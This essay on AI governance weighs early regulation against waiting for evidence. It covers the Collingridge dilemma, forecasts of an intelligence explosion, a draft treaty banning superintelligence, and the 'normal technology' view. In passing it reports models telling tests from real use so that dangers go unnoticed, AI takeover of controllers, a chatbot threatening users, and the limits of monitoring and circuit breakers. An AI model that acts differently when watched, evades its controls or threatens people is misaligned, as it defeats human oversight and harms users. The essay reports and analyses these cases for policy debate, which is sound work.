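# Planning in advance for advanced AI, and how scientists' public warnings shape policy

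## Why the timing of rules for a new technology is hard

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, public bodies and company practices that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of the debate about it concerns timing. Some of the harms that researchers fear most would come from systems nobody has built yet. Governments that want to prevent these harms have to act on forecasts, because waiting for proof means waiting until the systems exist. Prominent scientists have publicly warned that advanced AI could do grave harm and urged governments to prepare. Much of the vocabulary for these warnings and preparations comes from older disputes over cars, chemicals and nanotechnology.

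### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology and society, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can avoid a technology's bad effects only if they know about the effects and can still change the technology. He thought these two conditions seldom hold at the same time. He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," and that by the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) applies the quoted sentence to AI.

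Collingridge's example was the motor car, which *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) discusses in some detail. In 1908 it would have been easy to alter the car's design and use, but nobody could have forecast the air pollution, the lead in the petrol or the dependence on a fuel that runs out. Decades later these effects were plain to see but very hard to change, because other technologies had come to depend on the car and would have had to change with it. Collingridge called this entrenchment.

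Leaded petrol complicates the story because experts foresaw its harm fairly early. Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that many experts warned of the likely health effects in 1925, when leaded petrol was new to the American market, but that the phase-out began only in the 1970s. Something other than plain ignorance delayed control. The dilemma describes a common pattern well, but knowledge usually develops gradually, and some experts may warn of a harm before there is agreement about it.

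Collingridge thought the dilemma could be solved. He gave up on forecasting because he believed that people choose among new technologies in ignorance, without knowing even the odds of different outcomes. Instead, he proposed making "corrigible" decisions, ones where people can find mistakes quickly and cheaply and fix them at little cost. In practice, according to Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, this meant that a society should keep several technical options open and prefer those with low fixed costs when it cannot know in advance how much correcting a mistake will cost. It should also distrust projects with long lead times, very large units and specialised infrastructure. Collingridge's own examples of such inflexible technology included nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the US space shuttle.

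Collingridge admitted that flexibility has drawbacks, and Croy objects that this makes it hard to decide how much flexibility to seek. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution any better than they could have foreseen the pollution. Future mistakes might be trivial or rare, and a less flexible course may be more reasonable when a problem is pressing. Croy concludes that corrigibility needs some prediction to support it, and that some is usually available. For example, forecasting the effects of the electric car in 1990 was far easier than forecasting those of the car in 1908. The objection seems right. Anyone who proposes to keep options open on AI still has to guess how likely and how serious the mistakes are.

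### What AI adds

Transformative AI is AI that would change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which is close to the definition in *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026). The term refers to the AI's effects, regardless of how it works or how capable it is. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress that begins when AI systems do most AI research themselves, with each generation helping to build a better one. Winter and Bullock see an early version of this loop already at work, since engineers at some leading laboratories report that current AI systems write a significant majority of the code for the next ones. Writing code is only part of AI research, so these reports do not establish that an explosion has begun.

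The possibility matters for timing because Collingridge's dilemma assumes an order of events, which *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes. Engineers turn a new idea into products, the products spread, and their effects become visible as they spread. With the car, this took decades. If AI progress accelerated sharply, the time between "too early to know" and "too late to change" could be shorter than a legislature needs to pass a law. Lawyers call the general mismatch between slow law and fast technology the "pacing problem".

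The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and had over 100 expert contributors. It describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. If governments act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. AI poses a difficulty of its own, because models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could escape notice before release. The report also treats a wide range of futures as plausible, with progress up to 2030 stalling, slowing, continuing or accelerating dramatically.

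Collingridge worried about technologies becoming entrenched, and Bengio and colleagues point out that rules do too. Winter and Bullock, who argue against early rules, give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost immediately. Eguiluz and colleagues, who argue for regulation, use the example of aviation, where the odds of a fatal accident on a flight fell from about 1 in 25,000 in 1959 to 1 in 29 million in recent years as safety rules tightened. Aircraft and engines also improved over those decades, so the figures cannot show how much of the gain came from the rules, and neither example settles when to regulate AI.

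### Precaution and anticipation

People who want early action often appeal to the precautionary principle. The standard text is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), under which "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This wording is milder than the principle's reputation. It doesn't ban anything or require inventors to prove that their inventions are safe, and it leaves room to reject measures whose benefits don't justify their cost.

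A much stronger version forbids any activity that might endanger the public until its promoters show that it is harmless. Winter and Bullock call this bad policy because it ignores the harm that regulation itself can do. They object less to the European Union's version, which weighs the drawbacks of acting against those of not acting, and think it might be compatible with their own proposals. Another version applies to catastrophes, where some scholars argue that even a tiny chance of an unlimited loss, such as human extinction, outweighs a very probable but limited gain. Winter and Bullock answer that powerful AI might itself prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so forgoing it could also risk an unlimited loss. Their answer weakens the argument's arithmetic, but it does not show that AI is as likely to prevent such a loss as to cause one.

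*The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Guston, 2010) defines anticipatory governance as a capacity, spread through society, to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". Guston wants societies to practise on several plausible futures rather than rely on a prediction of one. At his centre in Arizona, social scientists ran a scenario workshop with a laboratory developing a device to detect disease before symptoms appear, and the engineers changed the focus of their research as a result. Guston places such work, along with licences, liability, standards and codes of conduct, between the extremes of "doing" and "banning". Critics doubted that the public could usefully deliberate about a technology it knew almost nothing about, and Guston answered them in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014).

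### Four grades of planning

Planning for advanced AI can mean at least four things: studying it, building the capacity to govern it, writing rules that take effect only when a specified trigger occurs, or restricting it immediately. These approaches differ greatly in cost and in how easily a government can reverse them.

Studying a new technology is the cheapest option. The US National Science Foundation first considered spending about $13 million on a single centre for nanotechnology and society, but instead funded two, with $6.2 million and $5 million for 2005 to 2010. Guston's centre, which got the larger share, dropped two of its four planned research themes, including environmental health and safety. A government can end such a programme just by letting the grant lapse. However, research alone doesn't oblige anyone to act on its findings.

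Capacity-building gives governments staff, information and legal powers now without yet restricting the technology. Germany took such a step on 8 June 2026, when its National Security Council decided to set up an AI Security Institute, according to LawAI (2026), a research institute on law and AI. Winter and Bullock list other measures, including reporting requirements for AI companies, protection for whistleblowers and the ability to test models before release. They expect taxpayers to bear nearly all the cost, and recommend that governments spend almost without limit. A government can close an institute without disrupting the industry, but recruiting the experts again would take years. The boundary between capacity-building and restriction is also unclear, because Winter and Bullock's list includes mandatory testing, which a company waiting for its results might well consider a restriction.

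If-then commitments take effect only when a stated capability or sign of danger appears. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which typically commit the company to adding certain protections if a model reaches a certain threshold. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes the same approach for public bodies, with triggers for closer human oversight, independent review or suspension. Such rules impose little burden until a trigger is met, but they depend on the capacity to tell when that happens, and a model that behaves differently during testing could cross a threshold undetected. A company can easily rewrite its own voluntary commitment. A threshold in a statute would be firmer, but harder to correct if the legislature had set it in the wrong place.

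Immediate restriction covers bans, moratoria and licences that developers must obtain before they build or release a system. Its main drawback is that people miss out on benefits, which are hard to count. Winter and Bullock suggest that overregulation of nuclear power probably led to hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution that cheap reactors would have prevented. Their estimate depends on how cheap reactors would have become, which nobody can observe. A parliament can repeal a restriction, but by then firms and agencies will have adapted to it, and the delay cannot be undone. Supporters of restriction can reply that some harms are also irreversible, and that withdrawing a technology already in use is harder than repealing a law.

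Many disagreements about "planning" arise because people have different grades of it in mind. Winter and Bullock reject anticipatory governance, by which they mean writing rules based on predictions. Guston also rejects prediction, but he uses the term mostly to mean building capacity. Winter and Bullock come very close to his definition when they warn that the "decisive window for proportionate action" may close before the risks are unmistakable. Bullock (2026) likewise contrasts capacity-building with "heavy-handed regulation" that would hold back the most advanced models until developers prove them safe, so his objection to precaution applies to restriction and not to the other three grades.

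European specialists show the same overlap from the other direction. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) surveyed 29 of them in two rounds in mid-2024 and found a consensus that whether AI rules last will depend more on enforcement than on the rules' scope or technical detail. Enforcement requires capacity, in the form of staff and money. The panel was small and included at most three people from industry, so it is better evidence about those who favour regulation than about the field as a whole. Disagreement remains over restriction and over how much a government must know before a trigger should be binding.

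### How a warning could reach policy

A public warning is a statement by scientists, addressed to the public or to governments, that a technology may cause grave harm. An open letter has many signatories and makes an argument, usually with a demand that officials can act on and opponents can attack. A one-sentence statement includes only what all the signatories accept, so it is easy to sign and to reuse. The best-known example, from 2023, called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but proposed no measures. Eguiluz and colleagues quote it in a footnote to support a passing remark about the future of humankind, in a paper that otherwise deals mainly with bias, disinformation and European law.

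A scientific paper lets others check its reasoning but reaches few readers outside its field. Someone who resigns in order to warn the public gives up a job, which makes the warning more credible and suggests inside knowledge, although the person may not be free to share the details. Testimony lets officials question a scientist directly, but it does not guarantee that they will act. Experts spoke against leaded petrol in 1925, at what became known as its "one day trial", but the fuel went on to spread around the world.

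A warning in any of these forms could influence policy in several ways. Press attention can put a subject on the agenda. Xavier, drawing on work by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, treats news coverage of AI incidents as an early signal of what will occupy the public and policymakers, but a poor measure of actual harm. A warning might also change public opinion, and politicians might then follow the voters. Scientists can advise governments directly, as the *International AI Safety Report* does, without recommending any particular policy. Or a warning may give officials who already wanted to act the respectable support they needed.

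Each way a warning could influence a law should leave different evidence. If the warning worked by changing public opinion, polls should shift before politicians do. If it worked through advice, the scientists or their proposals should appear in the drafting of the law. If it only lent legitimacy to what officials already planned, those plans should be older than the warning, and some version of the law might have passed without it. The fact that a law passed a few months after a warning doesn't show which of these happened, or whether the warning made any difference.

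People who give such warnings and people who resist them hold roughly three positions on planning. The first is that the worst harms from advanced AI may be irreversible, so governments should restrain the technology before those harms appear. The second is that forecasts of such harms are too weak to justify restriction, so societies should wait for evidence and meanwhile strengthen defences that limit damage no matter who has the technology. The third is that governments should hire staff, gather information and establish legal powers now, and decide later whether to use them.

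## The case for acting before harm appears

The case for acting early starts from the claim that some harms from advanced AI would be irreversible. Measures that might prevent them, such as treaties and inspection systems, take years to set up. Some work only while nobody knows who will control the most powerful systems, or while those systems are still hard to build. If all this is true, a government that waits for visible harm will act too late.

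These claims depend on one another. An irreversible harm that developed slowly would still leave time to respond to its first signs, and slow treaties would matter less if mistakes were easy to undo. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, use the example of a pandemic, which poses the Collingridge dilemma acutely. Closing borders works best before the disease has spread, so the case for forceful action can weaken even as the evidence improves. Epidemiologists have studied many epidemics and know roughly how infections spread, but nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, so the argument still requires a reason to think that AI would develop faster than the response to it.

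### A century of progress in a decade

The most detailed attempt to make this case is *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), which starts from growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the research effort AI could supply grows about 25-fold a year, because companies have 2.5 times as much computing power for running models each year and better software lets each unit of it do ten times as much. This growth has little effect on total research effort while AI does a small share of the work. Once AI contributes as much as all human researchers together, which they call parity, the total starts to grow at roughly AI's pace.

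They then ask how much extra research would produce a century's worth of technological progress in ten years, and answer with a standard model from growth economics:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \alpha S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

The left side is the growth rate of technology, *A* is its level, *S* is the number of researchers and *α* is a constant. The exponent *λ*, set at 0.75, reflects the duplicated effort when many people work in parallel. The exponent *β*, set at 2.4, reflects how new ideas get harder to find once people have found the easy ones. If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technology improves by 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year. Sustaining ten times that rate for a decade takes roughly 600 times as much research effort by the end. Reaching the higher rate takes about a 21-fold increase, and staying there as ideas get harder to find takes a further 40% growth each year.

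Research also needs laboratories, equipment and experiments that can't be sped up, so MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required growth in research effort to 10,000-fold. Their conservative scenario assumes that training runs stop getting bigger and AI does not speed up its own improvement, yet research effort still grows ten-million-fold in the decade after parity. They think a self-accelerating software loop is about as likely as not, but their conclusion doesn't depend on it.

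The margin is much thinner in a different model, which they try in a footnote. In this model, the new AI researchers quickly use up the work they can do in parallel, then have to wait for experiments that must happen one after another. The same ten-million-fold increase then speeds up progress only about thirteenfold, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find, and they concede that "the case no longer seems clear". So the forecast depends heavily on how much of science can proceed by thought and simulation. It also depends on when parity arrives, which they expect within two decades.

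In their view, such speed would make the pacing problem ten times worse. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would probably have led to a different and much riskier course. This part of the argument would hold even if the acceleration were much smaller, because a treaty that takes five years to negotiate would come too late to govern a development that takes two years.

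### What can wait and what cannot

MacAskill and Moorhouse call the hardest decisions that such a decade would bring "grand challenges". A development counts as one if the way people handle it changes the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth of the gap between human extinction and the best possible outcome. One is AI takeover, in which systems with their own goals overpower the people trying to control them. Others come from people using AI, who might build new bioweapons, swarms of insect-sized drones or far larger nuclear arsenals. A dictator with an automated army would no longer depend on soldiers' loyalty, and could use loyal AI systems to keep the regime's values in place for centuries.

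The list also covers the legal and moral status of AI systems, claims to resources in space, races that reward the least careful country, and persuasive AI that damages public reasoning. It includes the chance of great shared wealth, which societies could waste, and ends with issues nobody has thought of yet.

Some people who expect superintelligence think alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, is the only one of these problems that needs work now. They reason that if alignment fails, the other problems won't matter, and if it succeeds, superintelligence can solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly agree. They see little point in searching by hand for new drugs if AI will soon search far faster, and they would mostly leave nanotechnology and techniques for reshaping people's preferences until later.

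Other problems would arrive before superintelligence could help solve them. A small group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and would then control the superintelligence meant to restore the balance of power. Some solutions take too long, because officials need time to learn and leaders serve terms of several years. Early rules can also last. The Outer Space Treaty has remained almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, and governments may negotiate its successor around 2027.

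Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources after superintelligence to a 20% chance of having everything. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to share. This is a good argument for negotiating early, but the winner would still have to keep its promise when nobody could force it to. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible would be very hard, and hope AI could help.

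Most of the steps they propose for today are fairly modest. Governments should let civil servants use the best AI models, keep data centres and chip production spread across democracies, and start work on space law and on legal protections for AI systems that might have feelings. Developers should decide in advance what an AI should do if, for example, a president's order seems to conflict with the constitution. Researchers could together refuse to work for reckless companies while those companies still need them. Everyone could also agree on a sign that the intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers.

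Advocates of early action defend these measures as cheap insurance, which a homeowner has to buy before the fire. The comparison suits measures that sacrifice little if the danger never comes, but it is much less apt for a measure such as a decades-long halt, which might sacrifice a large part of what the policy is meant to protect.

### Why a demand for proof favours delay

Opponents of early regulation often ask for better evidence first. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI, in 2024, he said the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree that policy needs evidence, but they object to setting the standard of evidence so high that governments neglect whole classes of risk, and to treating the available evidence as representative.

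Part of their case is historical. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 Fred Singer wrote that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic measures. Casper and colleagues print both passages beside a 2024 letter against the Californian bill and invite readers to guess which is which. The passages are strikingly similar, but this proves little, because people opposing a groundless rule would use the same words. Tobacco is also an awkward precedent for acting before harm appears, since by 1965 doctors had plenty of evidence from patients, and the industry was disputing harm that had already happened. The early research on the ozone layer, an example Casper and colleagues take from the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, is a closer parallel. Scientists predicted damage before anyone had detected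 it, and their prediction led people to look for it.

Their stronger argument is that the evidence is selective, because companies decide what to disclose and researchers tend to study what they can measure. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers can easily find openly hateful statements by a language model, but the subtler prejudices in its word associations are harder to detect. A clean record can also mislead, as the space shuttle Challenger's nine successful flights did before its fatal tenth.

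Money is a further source of bias. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023, and most academic computer scientists in one sample had at some point taken funding or a salary from large technology companies. Five of the seventeen people who signed a prominent call for evidence-based AI policy had company ties that the article did not list. Such ties are a reason to check an argument, but they don't refute it. Organisations founded to study a danger can be biased in the other direction, because they have an interest in finding it. Still, a company knows far more about its own models than outsiders do, and has good commercial reasons to withhold bad news about them.

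Casper and colleagues respond by distinguishing two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, as when a food regulator bans an ingredient. Process rules govern how developers go about it, as when the regulator requires nutrition labels. They say thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it makes process rules more urgent because process rules produce evidence.

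They recommend fifteen such measures. Governments would set up AI governance institutes. Developers of the most advanced systems would register them and document:

- their intended uses, expected behaviour and basic facts such as scale
- internal risk assessments, and further assessments by independent outsiders
- plans for reducing risks to society, and monitoring after release
- security measures, computing power used and procedures for shutting a system down

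The authorities would see these documents in full, and the public would see redacted versions. Courts could compare a defendant's documents with its competitors'. Developers would also label AI-generated content and report serious incidents, and the law would protect whistleblowers. By February 2025, Britain, Canada and the United States had adopted only the first of the fifteen measures, the institutes.

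Mandatory documentation matters because companies otherwise have a reason not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns firms about engineers who report a design fault by email, since an opposing lawyer may later show the email to a jury. They answer the objection about cost by pointing out that the leading developers have already promised to do the most burdensome items voluntarily. They answer the worry that disclosure will lead to heavier regulation by arguing that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers. Both replies are reasonable, although the first hardly applies to smaller firms that have made no such promises. Their argument supports early disclosure rules, and because they distinguish these rules from bans, it leaves room to postpone a ban.

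### Prohibition until superintelligence is shown to be safe

Supporters of a ban think disclosure would come too late, because building the first superintelligence might be a mistake nobody could recover from. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, produced a draft treaty setting out how to put into practice the prohibition that a public statement had demanded the month before. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue that nobody knows how to align such a system. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. They say no other industry would accept that level of risk.

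The treaty would limit the computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The ceiling is low, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times that amount. People could keep using existing models, and specialised systems such as self-driving cars would be exempt.

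It would also ban some research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. A limit on computing alone would soon become ineffective, because better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² after a little over four years, and could fall below the level at which monitoring begins. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, so governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

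Governments would monitor AI computing by tracking chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Governments would trace existing chips through sales records, power use and surprise inspections, and follow new ones from the factory. Inspectors would then check whether the chips were running old models or training new ones. If a country openly broke the rules, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could escalate to other ways of disrupting the project.

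In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues that such checks could work. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines needed to make them. The largest data centres use as much power as small cities, and researchers have followed the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates using freely available satellite images. But as chips and algorithms improve, developing superintelligence might one day take so few resources that nobody could detect it, so the time to introduce an enforceable ban may be limited.

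In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (September 2026), Miotti urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot". His June essay describes what appears to be an earlier one. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic held back its Mythos model from wide release because of its skill at cyberattacks, and the US government then set up voluntary reviews of new models before release. Miotti considers this response far too weak, but officials did react to a dangerous ability before it had caused a catastrophe, which is some evidence against the claim that governments can act only too late. Scher and colleagues argue, however, that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, and that once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to police its use as well as the training of new ones.

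A milder proposal is to delay superintelligence, on the assumption that it will come. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a research non-profit, wants to delay it until 2040.

### Which risk, at whose cost, and with which rivals

Wanting to guard against catastrophe doesn't settle which catastrophe to guard against. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who favor precaution themselves, note that merging all advanced AI development into a single project would reduce the pressure to cut corners but give enormous power to whoever ran it. Wanting a slower intelligence explosion doesn't settle what to do either. They suggest that faster software progress now might help by leaving less room for a sudden burst later, whereas Scher and colleagues would ban much of the research behind that progress.

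Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, asks how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without building it, Marketing AI Institute reports. He expects a ban to end in an officially approved project run by governments, which already have armies and police. The draft treaty partly supports his prediction, since its possible conditions for lifting the ban include a globally monitored development project, along with years of success in alignment research and broad agreement that the methods work. Scher and colleagues accept that their inspections could help an authoritarian government, but they think the present course is worse because it might leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. Their judgment is plausible if superintelligence is near, but if it is far off or impossible, the surveillance would bring little benefit.

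Restrictions also harm people, such as patients who would have lived if AI had found a treatment sooner. The drawbacks that Scher and colleagues acknowledge include lost benefits, costs to industry and financial markets, and the end of America's technological lead. A badly drafted law could also reach further than its supporters intend. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes this objection to a bill before the US Congress, arguing that AI already in use has the traits the bill would outlaw, by the sponsors' own account.

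Supporters answer that a ban would only delay cures, whereas extinction would end everything. For people who die waiting, the loss is just as final, so the argument depends on numbers, particularly how much a ban would lower the chance of catastrophe. A high chance to begin with is not enough. If a halt merely drove the work into secret laboratories, the danger would remain, along with the harm from delay. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say it is hard to predict how well their safeguards would work.

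The value of a halt therefore depends heavily on whether rivals would join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without worldwide enforcement, the halt might last a couple of years before someone else overtook them. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government is worried enough to sign an agreement, and suggest starting with smaller steps to build trust.

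Miotti answers that no country gains from a technology that would overpower its own security forces. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, agrees in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, and wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home first and then gather a coalition. Their argument would hold if every government believed that superintelligence was uncontrollable, because none would then have a motive to cheat. But a government that thought its own scientists could control it would have a reason to cheat, because it would expect to gain an enormous advantage while the others held back. The ban therefore depends on rival governments agreeing that superintelligence cannot be controlled, and experts still disagree about that.

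Miotti also points out that people doubted nuclear nonproliferation, yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But countries refrained from using weapons they had already built, and several more countries built them after 1945. A ban on superintelligence would have to stop anyone from building the first one.

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that lawmakers in both the United States and Britain have introduced bills to ban superintelligent AI. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed calls by world leaders at the United Nations in September 2026 to rein in the AI race. That same month, more than 70 British MPs and peers asked their government to support a ban, but it told them that this was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

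## The case for waiting for evidence and strengthening defences

Many people who oppose a ban still expect AI to do serious harm. They doubt that governments can prevent it through nonproliferation, which means limiting who can build or hold a dangerous capability. They would rather invest in resilience, which means building many defences across society that limit harm no matter who has the technology. For example, a well-protected power grid is safer against every hacker, including those whose methods nobody predicted.

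The best-known version of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean similar to electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously, but over decades. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing, but argue for patience because other things have to happen before a new capability affects society.

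### From capability to effect

Narayanan and Kapoor begin by distinguishing what a model can do from what people do with it. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% of test takers on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge, and much of a lawyer's work calls for judgment that is hard to test. A new method can change legal work only after somebody turns it into a useful product and lawyers adopt it.

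They expect adoption to take decades. Electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because factory owners gained little until they rebuilt their factories around production lines. Where mistakes can kill, caution slows adoption further. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signs it relied on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, by which point a warning was too late to help. About 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it took up at most 3.5% of working hours.

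In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted, and that hospitals buying specialised software are among the most cautious. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The two sides are partly measuring different things, since a doctor can adopt AI by checking a treatment plan with a chatbot without the hospital being reorganised.

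The AI Futures Project is more concerned with AI companies, governments and armed forces than with hospitals. AI companies already use their newest models in research, and few regulations slow them down. If an intelligence explosion happened inside those companies, slow adoption elsewhere would not delay it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. Their argument is convincing for a new drug, which still needs trials on patients, but less convincing for a harm that needs nobody's approval, such as a cyberattack.

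Narayanan and Kapoor then argue that people and organisations will stay in control. Companies can audit and monitor AI systems, give them access only to what they need, and install circuit breakers that stop them when they cross a limit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to want such controls because unreliable AI is bad for business, and they think supervising AI will make up a growing share of human work. They also argue that an AI that took instructions far too literally would fail at small tasks long before anyone trusted it with large ones.

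The AI Futures Project agrees that these controls are valuable while AI is close to human ability. But ordinary computer security assumes that attackers have limited resources and that the defender's own tools aren't working against the defender. Neither assumption would hold against a hostile superintelligence, so the project thinks developers must make sure that AI doesn't want to attack people in the first place. It also doubts that companies are as careful as the argument requires, and points to the chatbot on the social network X that called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) accept part of this criticism in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, writing that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, though they think many of their main claims have held up.

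If AI's effects arrive gradually and people keep control, regulators can watch each use develop and respond to it. American regulators, for example, introduced new curbs on trading after the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. The 2025 guide applied this reasoning even to AI that improves itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) is more guarded, and considers the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by self-improving AI. The AI Futures Project predicted in its reply that self-improvement would begin within two to ten years. Much of the disagreement about planning is therefore about how fast AI will advance.

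### What to do about a risk that may be zero

Waiting for evidence also requires deciding how to treat dangers that nobody can yet measure. Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophic failure of alignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle whether it is. For example, early in 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. More observation is much less likely to settle whether there will be a nuclear war.

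Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose basing policy on the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no such record or rules, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor think a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

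The AI Futures Project argues that the distinction does not hold, because skilled forecasters also disagree about nuclear war, in one case by a factor of ten. It adds that no one has a precise model of how AI might erode social trust, a harm that Narayanan and Kapoor take seriously. The project argues that being very unsure whether something is safe does not justify treating it as safe. It compares Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning with the early weeks of Covid-19, when some people thought a pandemic too speculative to worry about because it was not yet certain that the virus would spread as well outside China.

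This is a good reply to anyone who would ignore speculative risks, but Narayanan and Kapoor would fund research into them. They also want "robust" policies, which help, or at least do no harm, if their assumptions turn out to be wrong. They oppose restricting the technology in the meantime. Their asteroid example also supports some planning, since astronomers could resolve the question only because they already had telescopes.

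### Four kinds of resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor sort the measures they favour into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets, against shocks of any kind
- building the knowledge and skills that defences depend on, through research funding, technical experts in government and transparency rules for developers
- defending against known risks directly, with early warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders who want to use AI
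- spreading AI and its oversight more widely, through open models that anyone can download, more competition and several regulators instead of one

They expect the first three groups to help however AI develops. The fourth would help if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing the fourth group cautiously and being ready to change course. However, Lawfare points out that governments may be unable to undo the release of an open model, so in that case a change of course might come too late.

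The AI Futures Project supports many of the same measures, including transparency, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and describes Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies". *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI deeply wrong but says their policy conclusions may be correct. It argues that powerful AI makes it more dangerous to slow one's own defences while adversaries improve their attacks.

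The remaining dispute is mostly about nonproliferation, which Narayanan and Kapoor think would make matters worse. If only a few companies could build powerful models, many products would depend on the same ones, and a single flaw would expose them all. Computer worms spread this way in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Few people outside the companies would have the access that safety research needs. Governments that relied on keeping models scarce might neglect other defences, and have little protection if somebody leaked a model.

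Restrictions built into AI models have limits because a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot detect whether the user intends to sell shoes or steal passwords. Email filters and safer browsers can stop the theft whether a person or a model wrote the message.

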